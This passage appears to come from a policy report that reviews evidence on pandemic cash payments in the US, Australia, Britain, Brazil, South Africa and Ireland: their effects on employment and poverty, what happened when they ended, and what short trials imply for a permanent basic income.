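e61's rule also shows that the American and Australian results are closer than they sound. The $600 supplement raised the typical recipient's benefit from about 50 to 145 per cent of former earnings, an increase of 190 per cent, which under the rule should have lowered job-finding by 40 per cent. Ganong and colleagues' weekly job-finding rates, 1.6 per cent with the supplement and 2.4 per cent without it, imply a fall of a third. The American researchers call their effect small because they compare it with older estimates and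 with the enormous job losses of 2020. The Australian researchers emphasise that there was an effect, though they too place it at the lower end of international estimates.

### The child credit

Parents could take a job without losing the 2021 Child Tax Credit, but the credit weakened the incentive to work because it no longer rose with earnings. Under the old rules, a mother of two with no earnings got nothing. If she took a part-time job paying $12,500 a year, she got a credit of $1,500, or 15 cents for every dollar she earned above $2,500. In 2021 she was entitled to at least $6,000 whether she took the job or not. The job therefore brought her $1,500 less than before, and she also needed it less. The earned income tax credit still added 40 cents to each dollar she earned, so most of the subsidy for starting work remained.

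The money might also help a parent take a job, by paying for child care or a car repair. *Effects of the Expanded Child Tax Credit on Employment Outcomes* (Ananat, Glasner and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 5 per cent of recipients said the credit helped them work more and 5 per cent said it helped them work less.

To find out which effect was larger, Ananat and colleagues used the Current Population Survey, the source of the official American unemployment rate. They compared parents with other adults in a sample of 504,364 people from April to December 2021, leaving out July, when the payments began. Employment among parents fell by 0.2 percentage points relative to other adults, which was well within the range of chance. In a second survey, of 478,026 adults, employment among parents rose slightly, but chance could also explain that change. The researchers did not find a larger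 effect among families earning less than $25,000, who had lost the most when the old reward for working was removed.

The margin of error on the first estimate is about one percentage point either way, so the data are compatible with a 1-point fall in parents' employment but not a 3-point fall. Ananat and colleagues checked for seasonal patterns by repeating the analysis on 2020, but that year is a poor guide to a normal autumn.

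In *Employment and Labor Supply Responses to the Child Tax Credit Expansion*, Schanzenbach and Strain (2024) reviewed this study and others like it, most of which found no effect on employment. For example, Brandon Enriquez, Damon Jones and Ernie Tedeschi found no change in labour force participation either when the monthly payments were running or when they stopped. Pilkauskas and colleagues surveyed users of the food-benefit app and found no fall in employment, though some users may have moved from full-time to part-time jobs.

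The main exception is a study by Han, Meyer and Sullivan, which found that in September and October 2021, employment among parents with no more than a high school diploma fell by 2 percentage points relative to similar adults without children, equivalent to about 400,000 workers. But the gap began to open in May, two months before the first payment. It closed by the following April, which fits both the end of the credit and the return of reliable schooling. The study did not adjust for differences between states or for parents' sex or marital status.

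Schanzenbach and Strain then ran their own analysis of the Current Population Survey, focusing on the parents whom the change should have affected most. They found no significant fall in employment among parents as a whole, among mothers, or among mothers without a college degree. Among unmarried mothers without a degree, employment fell by 4.5 percentage points relative to childless unmarried women with similar education. Their summary reports the fall for less-educated mothers in general, but it was significant only for those who were unmarried.

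This finding deserves some weight because there was a reason in economic theory to expect it for this group in advance. These mothers were the most likely to have had low earnings, where the old credit rewarded work. In another of the studies under review, Pac and Berger also found a fall, of 2.7 points, among single women caring for one child under six.

But single mothers were also the parents most likely to be kept from working by an unreliable school or nursery, and classes were still closing unpredictably in the autumn of 2021. Childless women, who did not need childcare, are therefore a poor comparison group. Many states had also been ending federal unemployment benefits since June, which may have pushed the two groups back to work at different speeds. The fall in employment among single mothers could also be one of the odd results that appear when researchers examine many subgroups.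 Employment rose for no obvious reason in two others: married women with two young children, in Pac and Berger's study, and families whose credit had not increased but had merely arrived monthly, in a study of bank data by Lourie and colleagues.

In *Child Tax Credit Expansion and Employment*, Saving and Zhang of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas followed Ananat and colleagues' approach but looked only at households with unemployed parents. They found that the credit increased employment, which contradicts the theory. The result would make sense if some parents could not otherwise afford the child care or transport they needed to start a job. It is also compatible with a fall in employment among single mothers, since some parents may have used the money to take a job and others to leave one, with little change overall.

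Eligibility for Brazil's emergency grant depended partly on having low earnings, and the evidence on whether recipients worked less is indirect. Nazareno and de Castro Galvao found that each real of aid was associated with about a quarter of a real less in household income. This suggests a rough upper limit on how much recipients cut back, but the true figure is probably well below that because the grant was aimed at families who had already lost earnings. The finding also doesn't distinguish between people leaving the labour force and people working fewer hours.

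Baby's First Years, a randomised trial that ran before and during the pandemic, avoids most of these difficulties. It assigned low-income mothers by lottery to receive either $333 or $20 a month, whether or not they worked. Schanzenbach and Strain report that the larger payment made no significant difference to mothers' employment over the first three years of the child's life. There was some evidence that mothers who received it worked fewer hours and were less likely to work full time during one pandemic year, but these differences were no longer significant when the researchers combined all three years.

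## What happened when the payments ended, and where they did not

Researchers can learn more about a payment's effects from its withdrawal, meaning its end or reduction. If hardship returns within weeks of the last deposit, the relief depended on continued payments, but if hardship stays low, the money may have had a lasting effect, such as clearing a family's debts. Researchers can also measure how much of the lost income people replace by working, which tests whether the payment was keeping them from work.

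Governments tend to withdraw support when the economy is improving, so some recipients who then find jobs would have found them anyway. The ideal test would compare places that stopped paying with places in the same economy that continued. The United States came close to this in the summer of 2021.

### The American cut-offs of June 2021

Three federal programmes for unemployed Americans were due to end on 6 September 2021: the $300 supplement, the benefit for self-employed and gig workers, and extra weeks for people who had used up their state benefits. Twenty-two states withdrew from some or all of them in June. More than 2 million people lost their benefits entirely and more than 1 million lost $300 a week, according to an early draft of *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Coombs, Dube and colleagues, 2021).

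In the published version of their study, Coombs, Dube and colleagues (2022) followed 16,253 people who were receiving unemployment benefits in late April, just before governors announced the cut-offs. The data came from Earnin, which gives workers early access to their wages and can see their bank deposits. Relative to the states that kept paying, the share of people receiving benefits had fallen by 36.3 percentage points by early September, and the share in work had risen by 6.8 points. Average benefits over the summer fell by $2,529 and average earnings rose by $292, so earnings replaced less than 12 cents of each dollar of lost benefits.

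CLEAR's *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance*, a review for the US Department of Labor, reports $281.50 less in weekly benefits, $38.30 more in weekly earnings and $243 less in total weekly income. It rates the study's causal evidence as moderate because the study was well conducted but states were not assigned at random.

People who lost benefits cut their spending quickly. In the draft, which used data up to 6 August, spending fell by $145 a week, or 20 per cent, which was 52 cents for each dollar of lost income. Ganong and colleagues estimated 27 to 39 cents when the $300 supplement ended, but they studied people with steadier earnings than Earnin's users, who are mostly low-paid and have little access to credit.

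Holzer, Hubbard and Strain (2021), in *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Reduce Employment?*, reached what sounds like a very different conclusion. They used the Current Population Survey to compare 18 states that ended both the supplement and the gig workers' benefit in June with 24 states and the District of Columbia, which ended neither. Among unemployed people aged 25 to 54, the share moving into work each month rose from 22.4 to 35.8 per cent in the first group and fell from 21.0 to 20.3 per cent in the second. The difference between these changes is 14 points, about two-thirds of the usual rate.

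The comparison passes some useful checks. The two groups of states had followed similar trends from February to May, and the gap shrank again in September, when the benefits had ended everywhere. Over the summer, COVID cases rose faster in the states that cut benefits, and restrictions eased more in the others. If anything, both differences should have made the estimate too low.

### Why a large effect on hiring made a small difference

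The two-thirds increase is in the share of unemployed people who start work in a month. A big change in that share can change unemployment, the share of people without work at a given moment, only slightly.

Of every 1,000 people aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work in the states that kept paying, 58 were unemployed in July 2021. At the usual rate, about 12 of them would find work in a month. Raising that rate by 14 points would add about eight more, cutting unemployment from 5.8 to 5.0 per cent. Holzer and colleagues get the same result. They estimate that the national unemployment rate would have fallen by only 0.3 points if every state had stopped paying in June, partly because many states already had.

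Coombs and colleagues also measured a level, the share of their recipients who had a job on a given date. In the states that kept paying, 21.5 per cent of the April recipients were in work by early August, which implies that roughly 7 per cent of those still out of work found a job each month. If 87 of every 100 recipients were still out of work in late June, 12 of them would have jobs two months later at that rate, and 19 would at a rate two-thirds higher. That difference of 7 people in 100 is very close to the 6.8 points found in the bank records.

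| Measure | Benefits kept | Benefits ended in June |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people aged 25 to 54 who started work in a month, July and August | 20.3% | 35.8% |
| Unemployment rate for that age group in the states that kept paying, July | 5.8% | 5.0% (estimate) |
| National unemployment rate, July | 5.7% (actual, with some states already out) | 5.4% (estimate, with all states out) |
| April recipients with a job by early August | 21.5% | 25.9% |

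The size of the effect on hiring is still uncertain. Holzer and colleagues mention that Arindrajit Dube, using the same government survey but a different set of states, found an increase of only about 25 per cent through July. In the example above, that would mean about 3 more people in 100 finding work, so the bank records fit the larger estimate better. But Earnin's users may not be typical of unemployed people. The later version of the Holzer paper, *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Increase Unemployment?* (2023), again finds an increase of about two-thirds, and lower unemployment in the states that stopped early.

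The researchers also disagree about which part of the cut sent people back to work. In their draft, Coombs and colleagues split recipients by when they lost their jobs. Those who lost them in February or earlier mostly faced losing all their benefits, and the cut-offs raised the share in work by 23 per cent. Those who lost them in May could expect to keep their regular state benefits and lost only the $300 supplement. Their increase was 2 per cent, which could be due to chance. Holzer and colleagues looked at Alaska, Florida and Ohio, which ended the supplement but kept the gig workers' benefit. The monthly flow into work rose by 8.3 points there, more than half the effect of ending both. Neither result is conclusive, because three states are a small sample and the people who lost jobs in May were finding new ones quickly anyway.

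The cut-offs hurt households financially. In the states that kept paying, the share of households with no difficulty meeting their expenses rose by 3.3 percentage points in July and August, perhaps because the monthly child credit began in July. In the states that had stopped, it rose by only 0.8 points. That difference is large for a survey of all households, most of which had nobody on unemployment benefits. Holzer and colleagues call the overall effect of the cut-offs on welfare ambiguous.

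### Child poverty after the credit expired

The last monthly payment of the 2021 Child Tax Credit went out in December 2021. Child poverty then rose back toward its earlier level, according to annual figures on the supplemental poverty measure, which includes tax credits.

| Year | Children in poverty |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 9.7% |
| 2021 | 5.2% |
| 2022 | 12.4% |
| 2023 | 13.7% |
| 2024 | 13.4% |
| 2025 | 13.4% |

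The first two figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022), the 2023 and 2024 figures from Children's HealthWatch's *Statement on 2024 Supplemental Poverty Measure Report*, and the latest from the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026). In July 2026 the government corrected an error in the poverty lines for 2019 to 2024. The correction changed the poverty rates for the whole population by at most 0.3 points and left the trend essentially unchanged, according to *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026).

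The jump in poverty in 2022 exaggerates how suddenly families' circumstances changed. The measure counts the whole 2021 credit in 2021, although families received half of it in the spring of 2022. It therefore overstates how much poverty fell in 2021 and somewhat understates the cash families had in 2022.

Stimulus checks and federal unemployment benefits also ended in 2021. If Parolin and colleagues were right that the expanded credit cut child poverty by 40 per cent, the rate in 2021 would have been about 8.7 per cent without it. Losing the expansion would then account for about 3.5 points of the 7.2-point rise in 2022, or roughly half. Meyer and his colleagues attribute less of the 2021 fall in child poverty to the credit, so by their account its expiry would also explain less of the 2022 rise.

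States stopped paying emergency food benefits in 2023, which contributed to a 5 per cent fall in the real value of all food benefits in 2024, according to CBPP's *To Understand Next Week’s 2024 Census Data, Keep the Bigger Story*. This came too late to explain the jump in child poverty in 2022, but it may have helped to keep child poverty high afterwards.

A weak economy does not explain why child poverty stayed high after the payments ended. The official poverty measure leaves out tax credits and food benefits, so it mostly reflects earnings and cash benefits. It barely captured the pandemic support, showing a fall in child poverty of 0.7 points in 2021. By 2025 the official rate for the whole population was 10.2 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1959. Families' cash incomes had recovered, but child poverty was still more than twice its 2021 level by the measure that includes tax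 credits and food benefits.

Inflation hurt families at the same time. American prices rose by about 8 per cent in 2022, so a mother spending $2,000 a month needed $160 more to buy the same things. If she had no earnings and two children under six, she lost $600 a month when the monthly credit ended. A family spending $6,000 a month needed $480 more, nearly as much as the same $600 credit. The poorest families therefore lost more from the expiry than from inflation, while many others lost about as much from each.

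Changes in food hardship in early 2022 are hard to attribute to the end of the monthly child tax credit payments. Ziliak and his co-authors concluded that the credit had reduced food insufficiency by around 25 per cent, so a full reversal would raise it by a third from the lower level. But food prices were also climbing, the Omicron wave was keeping people off work, and within a few months families began to receive the other half of the credit with their tax refunds. Comparing parents with childless adults, who faced the same prices, removes only some of the effect of inflation, because families with children spend more of their income on food.

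*Measuring Access to Opportunity in the United States* (Annie E. Casey Foundation, 2025) reports that child poverty in 2024 was about the same as before the pandemic, and would have been 25 per cent without any public support. Six months of payments had no visible lasting effect on the poverty rate, which is unsurprising because poverty in any year depends on that year's income. A better test of lasting effects will be how the children do at school and later at work.

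### Britain and Australia

Britain cut payments by only £20 a week, but this was a large loss for people on the lowest payments. A single, childless adult who had been receiving £94.59 a week lost 21 per cent of it. Prices would have had to rise by 27 per cent to reduce what she could buy by the same amount, so in the autumn of 2021 the cut reduced her purchasing power far more than inflation did. Over the following year, rising energy and food bills caused a second serious loss.

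Weeks later, in November 2021, the government raised the amount claimants could earn before their Universal Credit was reduced, and cut the reduction for each pound above that amount from 63p to 55p. Claimants with jobs could therefore recover some or all of the £20, but those without jobs recovered nothing. An average across all claimants would understate the loss among people out of work, who are the closest British counterpart to workers displaced by AI.

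In Australia, the supplement had ended by April 2021, before the worst of the inflation, so rising prices explain little of what followed. Valentine, Naidoo and Adamson interviewed 33 people on income support by telephone, according to UNSW Sydney. While the supplement lasted, recipients bought food and medicine, paid off debts and dealt with emergencies, and some could plan ahead for the first time. After the cuts, they returned to acute financial stress and felt more excluded. One woman who had shopped at Aldi now bought expired food from a food pantry, and another lived on one meal a day.

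Thirty-three interviews can't show how common such experiences were, but they are consistent with the e61 Institute's finding that recipients' average wellbeing and financial stress returned to their earlier levels. They also help explain it, because even after paying off a debt, someone whose benefit doesn't cover her food and rent will soon have to borrow again.

Australia also ended JobKeeper in the same week as the supplement, and it had already brought back most job-search duties. The UNSW researchers found that relaxing those duties had made the supplement more valuable to recipients, so some of the distress in 2021 probably came from reinstating them. The end of JobKeeper matters less, since most people living on JobSeeker had not been receiving it.

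### South Africa's grant

South Africa never withdrew its emergency payment. About 8 million people receive the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government has extended until March 2028 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). It now pays R370 a month, only R20 more than in May 2020. The government raised its other social grants in 2026 but not this one, according to SAnews' *Social grants to increase* (2026). By comparison, the old-age grant is R2,400.

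Parliament funds the grant one year at a time, and a permanent version would need a permanent place in the national budget. In early 2026 President Cyril Ramaphosa announced that the grant would become permanent, but the finance minister did not mention this in his October budget statement, according to GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026). Officials have drafted a permanent policy called Basic Income Support. The cabinet sent back a first version in November 2024 and asked for stronger links to employment. The Treasury still doubts that the country can afford the policy.

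A court case has delayed the policy further. In January 2025 a High Court found several of the grant's rules unconstitutional, including its income limit, and ordered the government to increase the payment progressively. The government is challenging that judgment in the Supreme Court of Appeal, which held a hearing in August 2026 but has not yet ruled. If the government loses, 3 to 13 million more people could qualify, and the Treasury estimates the annual cost could rise from about R36 billion to R74 billion.

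In *The labour market effects of cash transfers to the unemployed*, Bhorat and Köhler (2024) found that grant recipients became, on average, more likely to look for work, try to start a business and have a job, contrary to the common fear that benefits discourage work. They used an official survey based on repeated interviews with the same people. Because people began receiving the grant at different times, the researchers could compare changes among new recipients with changes among people not yet receiving it.

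One plausible reason is that looking for work costs money. In a country where many jobseekers live far from the jobs, R350 could pay for transport and mobile data. The grant was also too small to make turning down a job attractive.

The effect on employment did not last. Polity's *Special Covid-19 grants not only provided income relief* (2023) describes an earlier version of the study, which found no immediate effect, then an increase of 8.6 percentage points after one more quarter of payments, and then a decline towards zero. After a full year the estimate was slightly negative, but the researchers could follow few people for that long, and the result could be due to chance. The earlier version found no reliable effect on job search, whereas the later one did, so that result seems to depend on the details of the analysis.

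Recipients also had to be without work or income when they applied. People who apply at their lowest point tend to recover somewhat even without help, especially if the economy is reopening, as it was in late 2020. Comparing them with other people accounts for this recovery only if both groups would have recovered at the same speed without the grant. Polity's *Promises and limits* (2026), a follow-up, calls the earlier effects modest and short-lived. It adds that the grant's design has changed since 2020 and that conditions that year were too unusual to generalise from.

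Researchers disagree about how the grant affects hunger. Polity's *Flawed methods lead to dangerous conclusions on SRD lifeline* (2026) cites a study that credits the grant with keeping between 2 million and 2.8 million people out of food poverty. Two recent papers by Lateef Bello and Dorah Dubihlela conclude that such grants can have harmful unintended consequences. The Polity article argues that the papers' results show only that the grant goes to people with insecure incomes and is too small to solve their problems. This argument is persuasive because a grant for people with no income will always go to households that are short of food.

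South Africa shows that an emergency payment can last for years without becoming generous or secure. A recipient in 2026 has had the money longer than any American or Australian recipient did, but still can't count on it beyond the next extension.

### Ireland's payment to artists

Ireland introduced its Basic Income for the Arts to address artists' insecurity after the pandemic, according to Creatives Unite's *Ireland*. The pilot ran from August 2022 to February 2026 and paid €325 a week, well over three times the British benefit described above. Baker (2026) explains in *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* that the government chose 2,000 recipients at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants. About 1,000 others formed a control group.

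Recipients kept the payment however much they earned. It was still subject to some deductions because the government treated it as self-employment income when calculating tax and social benefits, according to BIEN's *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025).

Hot Press' *Early research findings of Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme* (2023) reports that after six months, recipients were spending 3.5 more hours a week on their art. Most of that time came from work in other sectors, which fell by 3 hours. After two years, the extra time on art was 11 hours a week. Recipients were also less likely than the control group to be depressed or anxious and more likely to be able to afford necessities, according to the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport's *Basic Income for the Arts*. The price of commissions did not change, which suggests that artists were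 not using the payment to undercut others.

A lottery decided who was paid, so this is stronger evidence than almost anything from the pandemic itself, and the gains were still there after two years. But the artists reported their own hours and mood in surveys that they knew might affect the scheme's future. Artists are also unusual in having work they badly want to do that often pays little. A laid-off accountant given the same €325 may have nothing comparable to spend the 11 hours on.

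In October 2025 the government announced that the scheme would become permanent. It will pay 2,000 artists for three years and then choose a different 2,000. More than 10,000 people applied, and Baker reports that by early December 2026 only 1,247 had been selected. The rest must wait until officials have settled the remaining appeals, which for some means 2027, according to The Irish Times' *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (2026). Baker, writing for a network that promotes basic income, complains that the new scheme is as temporary for its recipients as the pilot was, and more bureaucratic.

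The gap between the two schemes could show more clearly than the pandemic withdrawals did what happens when payments end. From February 2026, neither the pilot's recipients nor its control group received the weekly payment, and there was no lockdown to distort the comparison. If former recipients are still less anxious and making more art than the control group a year later, some of the benefit will have outlasted the money. The pilot's final report has not come out.

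### Why most of the payments ended

Most of the payments ended automatically because their laws contained sunset clauses, which end a payment on a set date unless legislators renew it. An end date makes an expensive programme easier to pass, but supporters must later win another vote to keep it. The House of Representatives passed a one-year extension of the expanded child credit in November 2021 as part of a much larger bill. The bill needed every Democratic vote in the evenly divided Senate, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused to support it, citing inflation and the national debt. If the original law had been permanent, the credit's opponents would have needed a majority to repeal it.

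Cost explains some endings better than others. It is the main obstacle to a permanent grant in South Africa. Ireland's scheme is cheap enough to survive easily, and *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027* (Casey, 2026) reports that the Irish budget for 2027 sets aside €34.4 million for the scheme. But cost can't explain why American states left the federal unemployment programmes in June 2021, because the federal government was paying for the benefits. AFP's *Jobless benefit cuts cause lost earnings, spending in US states* (2021) reports that in August the federal government told states they could use their share of $350 billion in other federal aid to continue the payments after September.

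Governors were responding mainly to employers who said they could not find staff. The complaint had some basis, since American employers were advertising 9.6 million jobs in May 2021, about 2.5 million more than before the pandemic. Ending benefits could fill few of those jobs. If all 3 million people affected in June responded as Earnin's users did, the cut-offs put about 200,000 more of them into work by September. Raymond Kluender, a researcher on the Earnin study, suspects that unreliable schools and child care kept more people at home than benefits did, according to Harvard Magazine's *Why Aid Cuts Didn’t End Worker Shortages*. He also mentions the risk of infection.

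Evidence of the benefits usually came too late to influence whether the payments continued. The Census Bureau published the record fall in child poverty in September 2022, nine months after the last monthly payment. The e61 Institute published its findings on Australian wellbeing four years after the supplement ended. In Ireland, by contrast, researchers reported results while the pilot was running, and the minister used them in the budget talks that produced the permanent scheme.

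The payments' effect on public opinion is harder to judge, because governments' decisions reflect much besides what voters want. The American child credit is one clue. It is now worth $2,200 per child, more than before the pandemic, but about 19 million children receive only part of it or nothing, according to *The Kid Angle*, a newsletter from the campaign group First Focus on Children. A credit tied to earnings kept its political support after the pandemic, but Congress no longer backed paying parents who had no earnings.

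The payments that lasted also had organised groups defending them. Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, brought the South African court case, and trade unions marched on Parliament on the day of the October budget statement. In Ireland the Green Party, which started the pilot and is now out of government, still criticises ministers over the new scheme's delays. American courts ordered Indiana and Maryland to resume federal unemployment benefits in 2021, but the other early cut-offs remained in place.

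## Why a temporary payment differs from a permanent one

Governments meant almost all of the pandemic payments to end within months, whereas a UBI would continue for life. According to the permanent income hypothesis, a standard idea in economics, people decide how much to spend and work based on the income they expect over many years. If that is right, they will respond much less to a temporary payment than to a permanent one.

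Suppose a man gets $500 a month for six months, a total of $3,000. If he spreads it evenly over the next thirty years, he can spend about $8 more a month. If the payments instead lasted all thirty years, he could spend $500 more a month, sixty times as much. If he earned 5 per cent a year after inflation on the unspent money, the $3,000 would support about $16 a month, and the lasting payment would still be worth about thirty times more. Few people would cut their hours for $8 or $16 a month, so if people plan this way, studying a six-month payment would greatly understate the income effect of a lifelong one.

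Many people don't plan this way. Ganong and colleagues found that Americans on the $600 supplement spent a large part of each extra dollar within a month. Someone who can't borrow, or who treats whatever is in the bank as available to spend, may respond to $500 a month much the same way whether it lasts six months or a lifetime.

People may also respond to payments they have not yet received. *The Effects of Emergency Government Cash Transfers on Beliefs and Behaviours* (Lopez de Leon, Malde and McQuillin, 2023) separates the effect of being in Brazil's emergency programme, including any payments people expected, from the effect of having just been paid. The study surveyed 2,382 Brazilians online in August and September 2020 and compared people whose pre-pandemic household income was just below the eligibility limit with people just above it. Those just below the limit worked 2.2 to 3.6 fewer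 hours a week.

That estimate seems too large. People below the limit were only 10 to 22 percentage points more likely to receive the grant, so for the estimate to be right, each additional recipient must have worked at least ten fewer hours a week, even though the grant was worth only about a fifth of these households' income. Some people probably used it to stay at home and avoid infection, but chance or other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The government also extended the programme twice in 2020, so it is unclear how many payments people expected.

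### Work when a benefit is about to end

A short programme can overstate or understate the substitution effect of a permanent one. A self-employed decorator who loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar he earns this year, but will keep every dollar next year, has a good reason to take time off now and work more later. If the same deduction applied every year, he would gain nothing by shifting his work, so the temporary rule reduces his hours this year by more than a permanent one would.

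Suppose a woman whose old job paid $700 a week receives $950 a week in benefits, $600 of it from a supplement that ends in four weeks. An employer offers her a lasting job at $700. By refusing it, she gains $250 a week for four weeks, or $1,000. If she then needs ten more weeks to find another job, she loses $3,500 by living on $350 a week instead of $700, so she would be better off accepting. If the $950 had no end date, she would be better off refusing for as long as she stayed on benefits, so in this case the temporary benefit discourages work less than a permanent one.

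Most people on the $600 supplement were closer to her position than to the decorator's. A UBI has no substitution effect of its own, so the main danger in relying on evidence from short programmes is that it understates a UBI's income effect.

### Correcting for the length of a trial

Economists first worked through this problem in the late 1960s and the 1970s, when the United States tested a negative income tax, a guaranteed payment that shrinks as a family earns more. Most families in these trials received it for three years. Metcalf (1971), in *Making Inferences from Controlled Income Maintenance Experiments*, asked what a perfectly run three-year trial would show about a permanent programme.

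In Metcalf's model, a household plans its work and spending over its whole life. A three-year trial gives it one instalment, while a permanent programme adds all the later ones, which count for less the later they arrive. If the household looks ahead *N* three-year periods and discounts at rate *r* per period, the later instalments are together worth *R* times the first, where *R* = [1 − (1 + *r*)^(1 − *N*)]/*r*. The income effect of a permanent programme is therefore (1 + *R*) times the one measured in the trial.

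| Annual discount rate | Multiply by, for a six-year horizon | Multiply by, for a thirty-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The last row may be the most realistic for people out of work, since Ganong and colleagues had to assume a discount rate of 22 per cent to fit the spending of unemployed people. For a six-month programme such as the monthly child credit, the same formula gives much larger correction factors, about 20 at a 10 per cent discount rate and 11 at 20 per cent.

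The trial also overstates the substitution effect, for the same reason as in the decorator example, but this error is usually smaller. Under some simplifying assumptions, the proportional error equals the share of the transfer that people save, multiplied by their spending on time off divided by their spending on goods. If they save 74 cents of each dollar and spend 15 per cent of the rest of their resources on time off and 85 per cent on goods, the trial overstates the substitution effect by 13 per cent.

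Metcalf warned that the results depend on households being able to borrow freely, choose their hours, adjust at once and know exactly when the money will stop. Poor families often can't borrow, and the woman with the job offer can't choose her hours. These constraints probably make the error in the income effect smaller than the table implies, and they can reverse the error in the substitution effect.

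### Three years or five in Seattle and Denver

The largest of the American trials, which enrolled 4,800 families in Seattle and Denver, varied how long the payments would last. It offered a quarter of participants five years of payments instead of three, according to Munnell, then research director of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. About half of the families received a guarantee of up to $25,900 a year in 2013 prices and lost 50 to 80 cents of it for each dollar they earned. Price and Song report in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (2017) that adults who had the guarantee worked about 12 per cent fewer hours while it lasted. In the two years after it ended, they worked about as much as the control group.

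The original analysis found that both men and women in couples cut their work significantly more with five years of payments than with three. But about 60 per cent of the households were also in a job-training experiment, and the analysis relied on strong assumptions about how training affected work. *Are There Treatment Duration Differences* (Stephens, 2007) relaxed those assumptions and found that the gap for men shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, while the gap for women almost disappeared.

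The theory predicts a small gap because five years of payments are worth at most 1.7 times as much as three, and both periods are short compared with a working life. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the much larger step from five years to a lifetime.

Partway through, the experimenters told about 150 Denver families that they would have the guarantee for twenty years. Even at a 10 per cent discount rate, that is worth more than three times a three-year promise, so they should have cut back much more. Price and Song (2025), in *Online Appendix for "The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance"*, report few significant differences between these families and the others. This is some evidence against a large income effect, but the group was small and its members may not have believed the promise, which was broken when the payments stopped early.

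Price and Song traced participants through government records for four decades and found that those who had received the guarantee earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group, or 7.4 per cent. The theory does not predict this loss, most of which came between the ages of 50 and 60. Each extra dollar of transfers reduced discounted lifetime earnings by $3.04. Saved transfers can't explain a loss that large, because a dollar in the bank replaces only about a dollar of pay. Former recipients may have lost skills while working less, or come to value their free time more.

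The researchers could match only about half of the participants from families with more than one child, so the result may not hold for everyone. The guarantee also reduced the reward for work far more than a UBI would. But if the result is right, three to five years of payments changed people's careers long after the official evaluation had ended. Researchers could not yet have seen any similar effect of the pandemic payments.

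### A permanent child credit

The most important argument about duration was over whether to make the 2021 Child Tax Credit permanent, as Democrats wanted. Corinth, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *The Anti-Poverty, Targeting, and Labor Supply Effects*, predicted that 1.5 million parents, or 2.6 per cent of all working parents, would leave work if it became permanent. They estimated that the credit would cut child poverty by 34 per cent if nobody changed how much they worked, but by at most 22 per cent after accounting for lost earnings.

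Most studies of the 2021 credit found no fall in employment, though Schanzenbach and Strain found one among mothers with relatively little education. Corinth reasonably objected in Senate testimony that people were misusing such studies to predict the effects of a permanent credit. Few parents would give up a lasting job for a credit that might end in December, but a permanent credit could affect whether a mother returns to work after having a baby.

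The simulations all concern a permanent credit, however, so duration can't explain why they disagree. The economist Jacob Bastian predicted that 413,000 adults would stop working, while an earlier National Academies report estimated 150,000 for a similar child allowance. Equitable Growth's *What the research says* counts three prominent simulations. Two predict small effects, and the one by Corinth and colleagues predicts a large one.

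The estimates differ mainly in how they treat the old credit's reward for working, worth up to $2,000 per child, which a permanent credit would remove. Landry points out in *The Expanded Child Tax Credit and Parental Employment* that earlier analyses had looked mainly at the income effect, which most economists think is small. Nearly all of the 1.5 million parents projected to stop working would do so because of the lost reward for working.

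To estimate how many parents would stop working, Corinth and colleagues assumed an employment elasticity of 0.75 for most single mothers, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in the gain from working reduces their employment by 0.75 per cent. They assumed 0.25 for other parents. The credit change reduces the gain from working by roughly 15 per cent for a single mother of two who earns $30,000, so in the model 11 per cent of such mothers leave their jobs.

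Landry finds this implausible. These mothers would give up $30,000 in wages, and they would receive the same $6,000 credit if they kept working. A few mothers are always close to leaving work, perhaps because child care takes most of their pay, and a small change could lead them to quit. But it would be surprising if 11 in every 100 were that close.

The 0.75 figure comes from research on the earned income tax credit. Henrik Kleven of Princeton examined five expansions of the credit and found a robust rise in mothers' employment after only one, the 1993 expansion, which came at about the same time as welfare reform and an economic boom. Employment also rose most among mothers with three or more children, although the larger credit was not aimed at them specifically.

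Corinth and colleagues reply that if welfare reform caused the increase, a child payment without a work requirement would partly undo it. But they overlook that the old welfare system could cut a mother's benefits by as much as a dollar for each dollar she earned, while most parents would keep the whole child credit when they took a job.

A mother who starts work because of a bonus may also keep working after it ends, because by then she has a job, a routine and more skills. The National Academies' *Pathways to Reduce Child Poverty* (2026) reports no study that has tested whether removing a bonus changes employment as much as introducing one.

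The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, is among those who defend the larger estimate. In a critique of Bastian's work, AEI (2024) calculates that about 650,000 low-income single mothers would leave employment under a permanent credit, not counting other parents.

The National Academies committee chose separate elasticities for the temporary 2021 credit and for permanent changes. The table gives the committee's figures for families with incomes below $80,000. The committee assumed that families with incomes above that level would not respond.

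| Group | Temporary credit in 2021 | Permanent change |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarried mothers | 0.45 (range 0.27 to 0.50) | 0.66 (range 0.43 to 0.97) |
| Other mothers | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Other parents | 0.06 | 0.065 |

In Metcalf's model, a temporary cut in the reward for work has a stronger effect than a permanent one. The committee's reasoning for the opposite view is more convincing, because people often take several years to understand a change in the tax code, and few parents can leave a job for six months and then get it back.

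For the mother earning $30,000, the committee's middle figures imply a 7 per cent chance of leaving work under a temporary credit and a 10 per cent chance under a permanent one, close to the 11 per cent in the larger simulation. The committee disagrees with Corinth and colleagues much more about married and better-off parents. According to Landry, more than a quarter of the 1.5 million earned over $50,000. The true number is therefore probably lower than 1.5 million, but the evidence from 2021 may still understate the effect on single mothers.

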